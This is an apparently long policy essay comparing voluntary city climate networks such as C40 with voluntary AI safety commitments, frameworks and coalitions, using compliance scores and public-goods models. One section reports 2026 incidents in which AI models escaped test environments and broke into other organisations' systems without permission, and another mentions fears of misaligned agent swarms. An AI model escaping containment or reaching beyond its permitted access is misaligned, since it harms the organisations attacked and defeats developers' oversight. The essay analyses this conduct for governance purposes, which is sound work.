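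The strength of the penalty also depends on how much help it removes. Bogotá relied on C40 for staff and consultants, while Amsterdam could probably pay for its own and would mainly lose prestige. The Cities Coalition for Digital Rights had the equivalent of about one full-time employee, so it had almost no help to withdraw.

### The Covenant of Mayors

The European Commission launched the Covenant of Mayors in 2008, funds the Covenant's office and has Commission scientists assess members' plans. Cities joined by choice and promised to cut their carbon dioxide emissions by at least 20% by 2020, the same percentage as the EU's target for greenhouse gases.

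Lot and colleagues report that Hsu, Tan and colleagues (2020) concluded that about 60% of the participating cities they studied were on track for their 2020 targets. This doesn't show that the Covenant caused their emissions cuts.

One problem is that the cities supplied the data themselves, voluntarily. Suppose 100 cities join a network, 40 report their progress and 24 of those are on track. The success rate is 60% among the cities that report, but it could be between 24% and 84% among all members. The lower end is more likely, because cities with disappointing figures have less reason to publish them.

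National policy can also account for much of a city's emissions cuts. If electricity causes 40% of a city's emissions and the national grid becomes 30% cleaner, the city's emissions fall by 12% even if its council does nothing, which is more than half of a 20% target. EU emissions fell by about 24% between 1990 and 2019, so a city that measured its progress from 1990 could have met that target just by matching the average. Part of Copenhagen's progress also came from national gains in wind power and biomass.

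Even a comparison with similar cities outside the Covenant could not separate the network's effect from that of the Commission's money, technical reviews and political support. The Covenant shows that a higher government can run a large voluntary scheme without fining anyone, but it does not show that cities could run such a scheme without a higher government's support.

C40 also depends on national governments, though less directly. The British, Danish and German governments help pay for its programmes, and C40 and its partners have helped more than 300 American cities use federal funding. According to the Danish ministry, C40's work with South Africa's national government and five cities led to a chapter on cities in a national climate policy and a new source of funding for municipalities. Beijing, Shanghai and Singapore are only observers because they need further approval to take part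 fully.

C40 also promotes the Coalition for High Ambition Multilevel Partnerships, whose member countries promise to work with their cities and regions on climate policy. The coalition has 77 member countries, according to Bloomberg Philanthropies' *Michael R. Bloomberg Launches Next Era of Local Leadership*. That C40 puts so much effort into winning over national governments suggests it doesn't think cities can do the job alone.

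### Who pays for the networks

C40 charges no membership fees and relies on donors. It took in $75.6 million in 2024, including some money for later years, and employed 435 people. Core funding from Bloomberg Philanthropies, CIFF and Realdania equals only about a fifth of that income, but C40 can spend it more freely than project grants. CIFF's *Grant Portfolio* lists a multi-year commitment of $34.9 million to C40. ICLEI also depends on grants, but it has some income of its own from membership fees.

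C40's core funders also have seats on its board. At the end of 2024, four of the nine directors of its main company came from the three foundations, including Michael Bloomberg, the board's president, and only three were city officials.

Critics argue that this lets funders set the agenda. In a thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, Defloo analysed six of C40's annual reports and found that they emphasised technical and market-based solutions, and that philanthropies played a leading role through their money and board seats. Annual reports show how an organisation presents itself, so they are weak evidence of who made a decision. C40 gives more direct evidence in its fundraising material, where it says its strategic funders' support "helps shape our strategic direction".

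C40 replies that mayors are in charge. The Steering Committee sets strategy, the board oversees operations, and the mayors who co-chair C40 appoint the board's president.

Denmark has helped fund C40's growing work on adaptation, such as preparing for floods, heat and drought. It gave C40 about $12 million in two grants from 2018 and has committed another 100 million kroner for work up to March 2030. The Danish ministry calls its funding "instrumental in driving C40's adaptation agenda". C40 built a resilience team after the Danish support began, and its plan for 2025 to 2030 made resilience a separate mission.

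This looks like a funder steering a network, but the ministry also reports growing demand from cities in the Global South and says the mayors of Freetown and London and the governor of Nairobi shared its sense of urgency. The ministry also has an incentive to exaggerate what Danish money achieved. Since the donor and the city leaders wanted the same thing, the case can't show whose priorities would have prevailed if they had disagreed.

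The data centre pact comes closer to a conflict of interest, because Google, one of C40's funders, builds data centres. C40 still published demanding terms for the industry, though they are non-binding.

Donors can also withdraw. In October 2025, CIFF's *Update for our partners* announced that the foundation would redirect its money away from American non-profits because it was no longer confident that it understood US policy on foreign funders. Fox Business' *British billionaire cuts off funding to left-wing groups* linked the decision to a campaign group's report on CIFF's grants, which had named C40.

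C40's main company was American and provided most of the income of its British subsidiary, a charity. According to C40, by 2026 the mayors' committee was guiding the British organisation, and the American board oversaw only C40's activity in the US. Neither account explains the change, but it would make it easier for C40 to keep CIFF's support.

The month after CIFF's announcement, Bloomberg Philanthropies promised $168 million for local climate work, including core support for C40 and the Global Covenant of Mayors. The announcement does not specify C40's share. One large donor can make up for the loss of another, but the network then depends even more on the remaining donor.

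### When members leave

A city can leave a voluntary network as soon as membership becomes a political problem. Cities in the United States left ICLEI during the campaign against Agenda 21, a non-binding plan for sustainable development that governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations summit. Around 2010, conservative activists began calling the plan a threat to private property and attacked ICLEI for promoting it. The Republican National Committee condemned Agenda 21 in January 2012, and Alabama passed a law against it that year.

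Neither Agenda 21 nor ICLEI could force an American city to do anything, but ICLEI still became controversial. Its lack of authority also made leaving easy, since a council could end the controversy by voting to leave and face no penalty. Leaving made no significant difference to cities' sustainability work, so the departures may have hurt the network more than they hurt its members' policies. Still, a network without binding authority has the most trouble keeping its least committed members.

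### When higher governments overrule cities

Higher authorities can stop even a committed city from acting. American cities get their powers from their states, which can usually take them back. In 2019 Berkeley, California, banned gas connections in new buildings, and dozens of other cities took up the idea, much as supporters of city networks would hope. More than twenty states responded by forbidding such bans, and a federal appeals court struck down Berkeley's in 2023.

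In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state and local AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and White House advisers to draft a federal law that would override state rules. His executive order can't cancel a state or local law by itself, which would take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling.

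The law that the order proposed would threaten cities less than it sounds. The order told the drafters to leave alone state laws on child safety, on how state governments buy and use AI, and on data centre infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms). If Congress treated local rules the same way, cities could keep most of the contract terms, registers and permit conditions they now use. Rules for private companies, such as New York's law on employers and employment agencies, would be more at risk.

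State and local work on data centre rules was still going ahead in December 2026. Seattle was preparing permanent rules, and Washington's governor was backing tighter state rules.

Cities sometimes win these disputes. Greece passed a law that let developers build higher if they met basic energy efficiency requirements. Athens refused to apply it, arguing that taller buildings would cause more emissions than the efficiency measures would save. Greece's highest administrative court sided with the city, C40 reports. Athens won because the court could bind the national government, a power no city network has.

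### Whether voluntary rules need the threat of law

Some political scientists argue that voluntary agreements work best in the "shadow of hierarchy", an idea that Fritz Scharpf developed in the 1990s. People bargain more seriously when they expect a government to impose a rule if they fail to agree. Suppose a voluntary rule would cost an organisation $c_v$, a law would cost it $c_l$, and the organisation thinks the law will pass with probability $p$ unless it accepts the voluntary rule. Accepting is then the cheaper choice if:

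$$c_v < p \, c_l$$

If the voluntary rule costs $5 million and the law would cost $20 million, the organisation should accept the rule once it thinks the law has more than a 25% chance of passing. If its estimate later falls below 25%, it has a reason to stop complying.

Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, showed that people can also govern themselves without such a threat. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she studied pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems whose users had made and enforced their own rules, in some cases for centuries. The arrangements that lasted tended to have monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started small and grew with repeated offences.

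Ostrom later applied these ideas to climate change and argued for a polycentric approach, in which many governments and groups act independently at different levels. On this view, cities don't have to wait for a treaty, because cutting emissions also brings them cleaner air and lower fuel bills.

C40's rules fit Ostrom's account fairly well. The mayors write them, C40's staff monitor compliance, and a failing city loses benefits before it loses its membership. But C40's members have less reason to police one another than farmers who share a canal. A farmer who takes too much water leaves less for the neighbours, who soon notice, whereas Milan is hardly affected if Vancouver misses a climate target. *Governing the Commons* also includes the condition that higher governments respect the users' right to make their own rules, which preemption takes away.

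The evidence from cities favours Ostrom's view that local action can start without a national mandate. Hanover's council voted for a climate strategy in 1990, though no national law required one. Krause found that ICLEI membership increased climate work in American cities, which had no federal duty to cut their emissions.

Governments mattered more for how widely action spread. Once their governments intervened, France and Britain accounted for about half of the new climate strategies in Hakelberg's sample. Britain later made its voluntary standard for algorithm registers mandatory for central government. These cases support using law, but they are weak evidence for the shadow of hierarchy, because the governments acted rather than just threatening to. None of the studies of city networks measured whether cities acted because they expected a law.

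The third premise therefore holds best for cities that already want to act. There is little evidence that a network has got many reluctant cities to act without a legal duty, outside money or practical help from a higher government.

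## What voluntary AI safety commitments have changed

Since 2023, AI developers have signed several safety agreements that nobody can legally enforce. These agreements have most influenced what the companies publish. At least twelve developers have written plans for handling severe risks, and some probably did so because of a deadline they accepted at a summit in Seoul. There is much less evidence that the agreements changed how anyone trains, secures or releases a model, and nobody has measured whether they prevented harm.

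Adoption, practice and result mean much the same for developers as for cities. A developer adopts a standard when it signs an agreement or publishes a policy. Its practice includes how its staff test models, how they protect the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and whether they ever withhold a model from release. A result would be fewer cyberattacks, thefts or accidents involving AI.

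### Who promised what

| Agreement | Who takes part | Main terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 16 companies by July 2024 | Eight commitments on testing, security, sharing information and public reporting |
| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, then Amazon and Meta from May 2024 | An industry association that publishes technical reports on safety practices |
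| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct, October 2023 | Any organisation that chooses to report | Eleven commitments and, since February 2025, a public questionnaire |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 20 companies | Publish a safety framework, set limits on risk and stay within them |
| International network of AI safety institutes, 2024 | Nine countries and the EU | Government testers share methods and run joint exercises |
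| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | Four layers of controls and audits |

The Seoul text contained the most demanding commitments for companies. As *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains, signatories had to define the point at which a risk becomes intolerable. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below that point.

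The 2023 White House commitments were looser. The first seven companies' commitments covered only models more powerful than any yet released, so a new model that matched the best one was not covered. For the eight companies that signed that September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

The G7 code relies on self-reporting. The OECD publishes companies' answers to the questionnaire, and its *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025) summarises reports from 20 organisations. This makes it easier to compare what companies say they do, but the OECD does not audit the answers.

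President Donald Trump and six companies signed the newest agreement on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives all their reports. The terms are more concrete than those of the 2023 commitments, but the accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), while Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called it "a start".

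### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's written policy for testing and controlling its most capable models. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced one, over half of them in 2025. Most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act on their own.

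The timing suggests that the Seoul commitments prompted some of these documents. Signatories had promised to publish by the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published in the weeks around it. The EU was also drafting rules that would require similar documents, but its deadlines came later. The evidence is weaker for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had frameworks before the Seoul summit began. Similarly, some C40 members had a climate strategy before they joined.

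Eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones (MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI), still had not published a framework in late 2025, and they faced no penalty. A 60% publication rate is respectable for an unenforced promise, particularly as anyone could see who had broken it.

It is much harder to tell whether a company follows its framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), a study for the non-profit SaferAI, assessed 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria covering how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. Scores were low, partly because, as the researchers acknowledge, the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed risks for decades. Their more damaging finding is that the frameworks are often too vague for an outsider to predict what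 a company will do, or to determine afterwards whether it kept its commitments.

The frameworks also don't amount to a common standard. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) cites a review in which METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found no shared threshold for what counts as a dangerous capability. If two companies discovered the same capability in their models, one company's policy might require it to act while the other's allowed it to continue.

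### How companies scored on the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to measure compliance. The team divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find flaws. Two researchers independently scored each of the 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

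The average was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. But some of the figures need interpretation:

| Commitment or indicator | Average score | What lies behind it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting what a model can do | 100% | Companies want customers to know this anyway |
| Labelling AI-made sound and images | 92% | Many companies passed because they make no such models; those that do averaged 84% |
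| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |
| Sharing non-public information with governments | 12.5% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic qualified |
| Helping citizens understand AI | 0% | No company qualified |

These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. Except on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence, and a company with excellent security may have good reason to say little about it. Some of the companies that scored zero on model-weight security hardly develop models of their own. Other scores were generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because of a partnership with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms hides some abuse from detection. The true rate of compliance could therefore be higher or lower than 53%.

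The study also doesn't show what the companies would have done without the commitments. It has no scores from before July 2023, and some of the promised work had already begun. OpenAI, for example, brought in outside experts to attack GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report, six months after making a commitment, on what they did for each promise and whether they would have done it anyway. If the White House had required such reports, it would be much easier to judge what the commitments changed.

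### Access for government testers

A few companies went further and let government testers examine their models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute that gave it direct access to their models to assess risks. In late 2024, the institute and its British counterpart tested one model from each company before release. This clearly changed practice by letting outsiders see something they could not have seen before, but each company could still decide what to do about the findings.

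The network of these institutes is the closest thing in AI safety to a city network. Its members are public bodies that take part voluntarily, learn from one another and can't give one another orders. But unlike Amsterdam, which can publish a list of its own algorithms, an institute has to ask a company for access to a model. The agreements that provided access were between one institute and one company, so the network deserves little credit for them. The network has instead contributed to testing methods, through exercises in which several institutes test the same model and compare results.

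Like city networks, the institutes depend on national politics. Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025, as their governments shifted attention to security and, in the American case, to standards and innovation.

Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get roughly the same access as employees. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes this as a voluntary and unilateral step, taken before the White House accord recommended something similar to the whole industry.

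### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first safety framework from a major developer. It defined levels of capability and the protections each would require. If a model reached a level before the protections were ready, Anthropic would pause the model's training or delay its release.

The company loosened this promise in stages. Version 2.0, in October 2024, let the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy approve "interim measures" that were faster or simpler than the required protections but supposed to be equally safe. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to companies' frameworks, found no public explanation from Anthropic for this change. Some observers also considered a further revision in May 2025 a weakening. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that no outside body had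 the standing to object to that revision or demand reasons for it.

In February 2026, Version 3.0 removed the promise to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME one reason was that it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic said it wanted promises that were difficult but achievable for one company, and a separate account of what the whole industry should do.

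This time the company announced the change, though not every part of it. *Silent Revision* notes that Anthropic also dropped a commitment about deleting a model's weights, and that its post covered this only by saying that it was dropping hard unilateral commitments in general.

The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) added some duties. It provides for published risk reports, outside review of those reports and a roadmap of safety work, and it has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026, according to its own list of versions.

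Critics took the episode as evidence about voluntary commitments in general. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outside observers believed Anthropic had broken its word, and asks why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't keep. The criticism is fair with regard to reliability, since people who joined, funded or defended Anthropic because of the pledge had no way to hold the company to it. But a pledge that a company can withdraw may still influence its staff while it lasts, by giving them deadlines for building protections. Officials in Offenbach similarly used their city's membership of the Climate Alliance to argue for work that nobody could force the city to do.

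### Anthropic's six-week delay

Nine months later, on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had nevertheless delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that the company had decided its next generation of models required better alignment (getting a model to behave as intended) and better security than it had at the time, so it moved the start from November to January. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks was "very substantial" when leading American developers were rarely more than a few months apart.

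Anthropic paused some model launches and promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, used a model to estimate that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they suspected this was slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is so small because the company continues its research during the delay, using the models it already has.

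The 14-day wait could matter more because it would apply to every new frontier model, so the delays add up:

| Measure | Estimated delay | Milestone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six-week training delay | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | AI that fully automates AI research |
| 14-day wait | About 4 weeks | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day wait, separate run | 37 days | Superintelligence |
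| 60-day wait, separate run | 126 days | Superintelligence |

The last two rows come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). It also uses the AI Futures Project's model, so its agreement with Lifland is not independent confirmation. Lifland's estimates assume that the wait stays in place the whole time AI is speeding up its own development, whereas Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

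Some critics think all of this is far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He writes that Anthropic proposes to slow to about 85, but the driver needs to stop. Lifland called the essay a step in the right direction but wanted a pause in AI research and development, followed by negotiations with China.

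The forecasts measure only part of the delay's purpose. Anthropic said it needed the time to secure its weights and improve alignment, and a company could do both without changing when dangerous capabilities arrive. Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether Anthropic used the six weeks well unless its embedded evaluators can publish what they saw.

Neither the White House accord nor the Frontier Model Forum had called for the delay, and Anthropic had already withdrawn the policy that might have required it, so no coalition can take credit for it. The delay shows that a company can accept some disadvantage without a binding promise, but also that the company then decides when to pause, for how long and under what conditions to start again.

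### The 2026 security incidents

The clearest evidence about the results of voluntary commitments is discouraging. In 2026 Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Mascellino reports that Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond their test environments. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's leaders dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' systems.

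All three companies had signed both the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul commitments and had published safety frameworks. The agreements did not prevent the incidents. They may have prevented others, but this is hard to test because the companies that signed also have the models most capable of hacking, which leaves no comparable group of developers without commitments.

Voluntary disclosure may not be the only reason the public knows about the incidents. By 2026, European and Californian rules also dealt with reporting serious incidents, and the victims had their own reasons to complain. The September accord came after the incidents and included a term on models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways, so in this case the incidents shaped the commitment.

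### When voluntary terms become law

The frameworks' most lasting effect may be on legislation. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research centre GovAI (unconnected with San José's GovAI Coalition), describes voluntary frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Legislators could require other companies to produce a document that leading companies already produced.

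SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. This has changed the status of some of Anthropic's promises. When version 3.0 of its policy appeared, *Silent Revision* found language on testing and reviewing security controls in the Frontier Compliance Framework, a companion document Anthropic had written to meet legal requirements. Anthropic can rewrite that document too, but the law requires it to have one.

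The EU uses a voluntary code to help companies comply with binding law. Since August 2025, the AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models. Providers of the most capable models have extra duties, including assessing risks, keeping the models secure and reporting serious incidents. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet these duties. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show the Commission in some other way that they do.

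Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, run its own evaluation of a model, restrict the model's sale in the EU, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No city network or AI coalition has comparable powers.

In October 2026, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described that year's incidents as the first test. By then the Commission's AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that formal investigations could begin that month into agents that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and three other firms.

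The Commission might still lose. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing inside a company. If they are right, the law would not apply to the stage of development at which these models escaped. Even so, the companies have had to answer the Commission's questions, whereas nobody could demand an answer when Anthropic revised its policy.

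Britain is seeking a voluntary agreement between governments as a first step. In a November 2026 announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's Office said it would use the country's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. No government has yet adopted the proposal.

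Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A parliamentary committee had called for such a bill in September. The compact could prepare the way for legislation, as the safety frameworks did in California, but it could also give the government a reason to delay it. Delay would weaken the threat of legislation, known as the "shadow of hierarchy", and voluntary rules may work better under that threat.

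### How much credit the coalitions deserve

The Frontier Model Forum provides the strongest statistical case for a coalition. In Wang and colleagues' scoring, its six members took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the ten other companies. The Forum had published advice on meeting voluntary commitments.

Most of this gap is probably a selection effect. The Forum is for companies that build frontier models, and those companies have the most money, the largest safety teams and the most documents to score. Amazon and Meta had belonged for only seven months when the researchers stopped collecting evidence, yet both scored 67%, far above the outsiders' average. The four founders averaged 78%, which could mean that longer membership helps or that the keenest companies founded the Forum. A small part of the gap is circular, because companies met one of the 30 indicators largely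 by belonging to the Forum.

Companies that signed early also scored higher. The seven that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. But six of those seven were current or future members of the Forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, but it had lost most of its staff to Microsoft by then, so its score is weak evidence about the effect of signing early. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signers' existing business practices were closer to the commitments.

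Amodei credits competition instead. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", one company adopts a safety practice, recruits say they chose the company because of it, and rivals copy it to avoid losing people. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar influence. This could explain why OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's, before any coalition required them to. However, the evidence for the recruits' influence is his own account. That account is also somewhat at odds with one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its promise to pause, that competitors were not holding back.

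Both could be true if competition spreads cheap practices and discourages expensive ones. The White House scores suggest that it does. Every company reported what its models can do, which helps sales, but few showed that they protected their model weights well or paid outsiders to find flaws.

People inside the companies seem to accept that the hardest steps, such as slowing development, need governments. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace. Amodei's November essay likewise called for legislation on risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and the speed of development. His critics doubt his motives, but they also want more than voluntary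 promises. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when it first proposed slowing it, and questioned whether the industry should police itself at all.

The coalitions can therefore most plausibly claim credit for the frameworks that appeared around the Seoul deadline. Their claim is weaker for the earlier frameworks, which companies started themselves, and for the reporting of capabilities, which customers would have demanded anyway. They have had the least effect on reluctant companies. Apple signed the White House commitments a year after the first group and scored 13%, and the eight Seoul signatories without a framework faced no consequences. The AI Act's duties, by contrast, apply to Meta even though it refused to sign the code.

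## How far the experience of cities applies to AI developers

The fourth premise is that what has worked for cities would also work for AI. It is strongest for public bodies that buy AI, which are in nearly the same position as cities in a climate network, and weakest for developers that promise to slow down or withhold a model. Such a developer loses revenue to its rivals and may break competition law, and its promise may do little for safety if one capable rival carries on.

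### Cities and three kinds of AI coalition

An AI coalition can consist of companies, governments or public buyers, and each differs from a city network in its own way.

| Property | City networks | AI companies | Governments | Public buyers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do members compete over what they promise? | Seldom | Directly | The leading powers do | Hardly |
| Whom do they answer to? | Voters | Investors and customers | Voters, in democracies | Voters |
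| Can they share methods? | Freely | Some safety methods | Testing methods | Freely |
| Can outsiders observe results? | Roughly | Barely | At home, with legal powers | In the products they buy |
| How fast does the thing they regulate change? | Over years | Over months | Over months | Over months |
| Do they control what they promise? | Partly | Mostly | Where they legislate | For their own use |

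Cities compete for investment and events, but seldom over climate work itself. Hanover learned from Toronto while the two were bidding against each other for a world's fair. AI companies compete over how capable their models are and how soon they release them, and a slowdown would restrict both. This competition is a serious problem for a company coalition that wants to slow development, but much less of one for a coalition that shares test methods. Rivalry between the United States and China creates a similar problem for governments. Public buyers of AI hardly have this problem, since San José loses nothing if a supplier gives Phoenix an honest error rate.

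Mayors answer to residents, who get cleaner air and lower fuel bills from some climate measures, while AI companies answer to investors and customers, who may lose from a slowdown in AI development. In September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind them, arguing that an agreement to slow down would reduce what subscribers get for their money (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

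A city can copy another's climate plan without harming the city that wrote it. AI companies can likewise share some safety research, but a developer can't publish exactly how it protects its model weights without helping thieves. Government institutes can share testing methods, though they have good reason to keep findings about weapons secret. Public agencies that buy AI can share almost everything, as the GovAI Coalition shares its templates.

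Outsiders can roughly estimate a city's emissions without its cooperation, but they can't tell from outside a data centre what its computers are training. Anyone checking a developer's promise therefore needs either permission or a legal power to go in. Success is also hard to recognise, because a coalition that prevented a disaster would leave little evidence that it had. Public buyers have an easier task, since they can test a product before they pay for it.

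AI's speed of change weakens the case for all three kinds of coalition. C40's current standards run for five years. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) cites a METR finding that the length of the software tasks AI can complete on its own doubles roughly every four months. Over five years, that would be fifteen doublings, making the tasks about 33,000 times longer. That pace may not last, but a rule that names a particular capability could be obsolete long before a C40-style review. This affects public buyers least, because a duty to report error rates or keep a person in charge still applies to newer models.

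Companies have more control than cities over whether they can do what they promise. Copenhagen's climate plan relied on a congestion zone that needed national approval and never got it, whereas a developer can stop training its own model if its executives decide to, as Anthropic did. A company loses that control once it publishes a model's weights, because anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model and try to remove its safeguards.

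### What seven out of ten is worth

How much a partial coalition achieves depends on how its members' efforts combine. Economists traditionally assumed that contributions to a public good, which benefits people whether or not they helped provide it, simply add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. Under the weakest-link rule the total depends on the smallest contribution, and under the best-shot rule it depends on the largest. If $x_i$ is what member $i$ contributes, the total $X$ is one of these:

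$$X_{\text{sum}} = \sum_i x_i \qquad X_{\text{weakest link}} = \min_i x_i \qquad X_{\text{best shot}} = \max_i x_i$$

Cutting carbon emissions is additive, because a tonne saved in Milan helps regardless of what Vancouver does. A sea wall follows the weakest-link rule, because the water comes in at the lowest stretch. Inventing a vaccine follows the best-shot rule, because one successful laboratory is enough. Barrett makes similar distinctions between problems facing states in *Why cooperate?*, and devotes a separate chapter to mutual restraint, in which states agree on what they ought not to do.

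Suppose seven of ten AI developers adopt a safety practice and three refuse. If each developer would otherwise cause a tenth of the harm and the practice prevents it completely, the seven achieve 70% of the possible benefit. But if the harm is a single disaster that any developer without the practice is certain to cause, the seven achieve nothing. Even nine adopters would achieve nothing, because the tenth developer would still cause the disaster.

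Most real dangers are less certain than that. If each of $k$ careless developers independently has a probability $p$ of causing the disaster, the chance that it happens is:

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

| Chance that one careless developer causes the disaster | Risk with ten careless developers | Risk with three careless developers | Share of the risk removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9.6% | 3.0% | 69% |
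| 10% | 65.1% | 27.1% | 58% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 87.5% | 12% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

A partial coalition is worth almost as much as in the additive case if each careless developer is unlikely to cause a disaster, but very little if each is likely to. So people who disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is will also disagree about whether an incomplete coalition is worth having. The calculation assumes that all ten developers are equally dangerous. If the three that refuse build the most capable models, the coalition achieves less.

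The weakest-link rule has the advantage of discouraging free riding, because someone who shirks can't rely on the others to make up the difference and so loses along with everyone else. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer predicted that people would free ride least under this rule, and their experiments strongly confirmed it. AI developers would have the same incentive if they all believed that one careless company could ruin them too, and if carelessness brought no profit. But a company that skips a safety test can release its model sooner, and its executives may think the danger is exaggerated.

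### Which AI risks add up

The total harm from wrongful decisions by public agencies is the sum of the harm in each place, so a city that corrects a biased welfare algorithm protects its own residents whatever other cities do. The same is true of discrimination by hiring software and of much of the noise and pollution from data centres. These are also the problems that city networks have worked on, so a network of public buyers could do a lot of good without recruiting everyone.

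The theft of a dangerous model's weights is close to the opposite case, because a single leaked copy could serve every criminal who wants it. Help with biological weapons is similar, since an attacker will look for the least guarded of the capable models. Loss of control could also start with one developer, because one sufficiently capable swarm of misaligned AI agents would be enough. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, feared that AI might be only six months to a year away from a swarm that could hijack computers across the whole internet.

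Protection against cyberattacks depends partly on the least guarded model, because attackers can switch to it, and partly on how many potential victims defend themselves, because every hospital that repairs its software reduces the damage attackers can do. In safety research, one company can discover a method that all the others could use (best shot), but the benefit then depends on how many of them adopt it.

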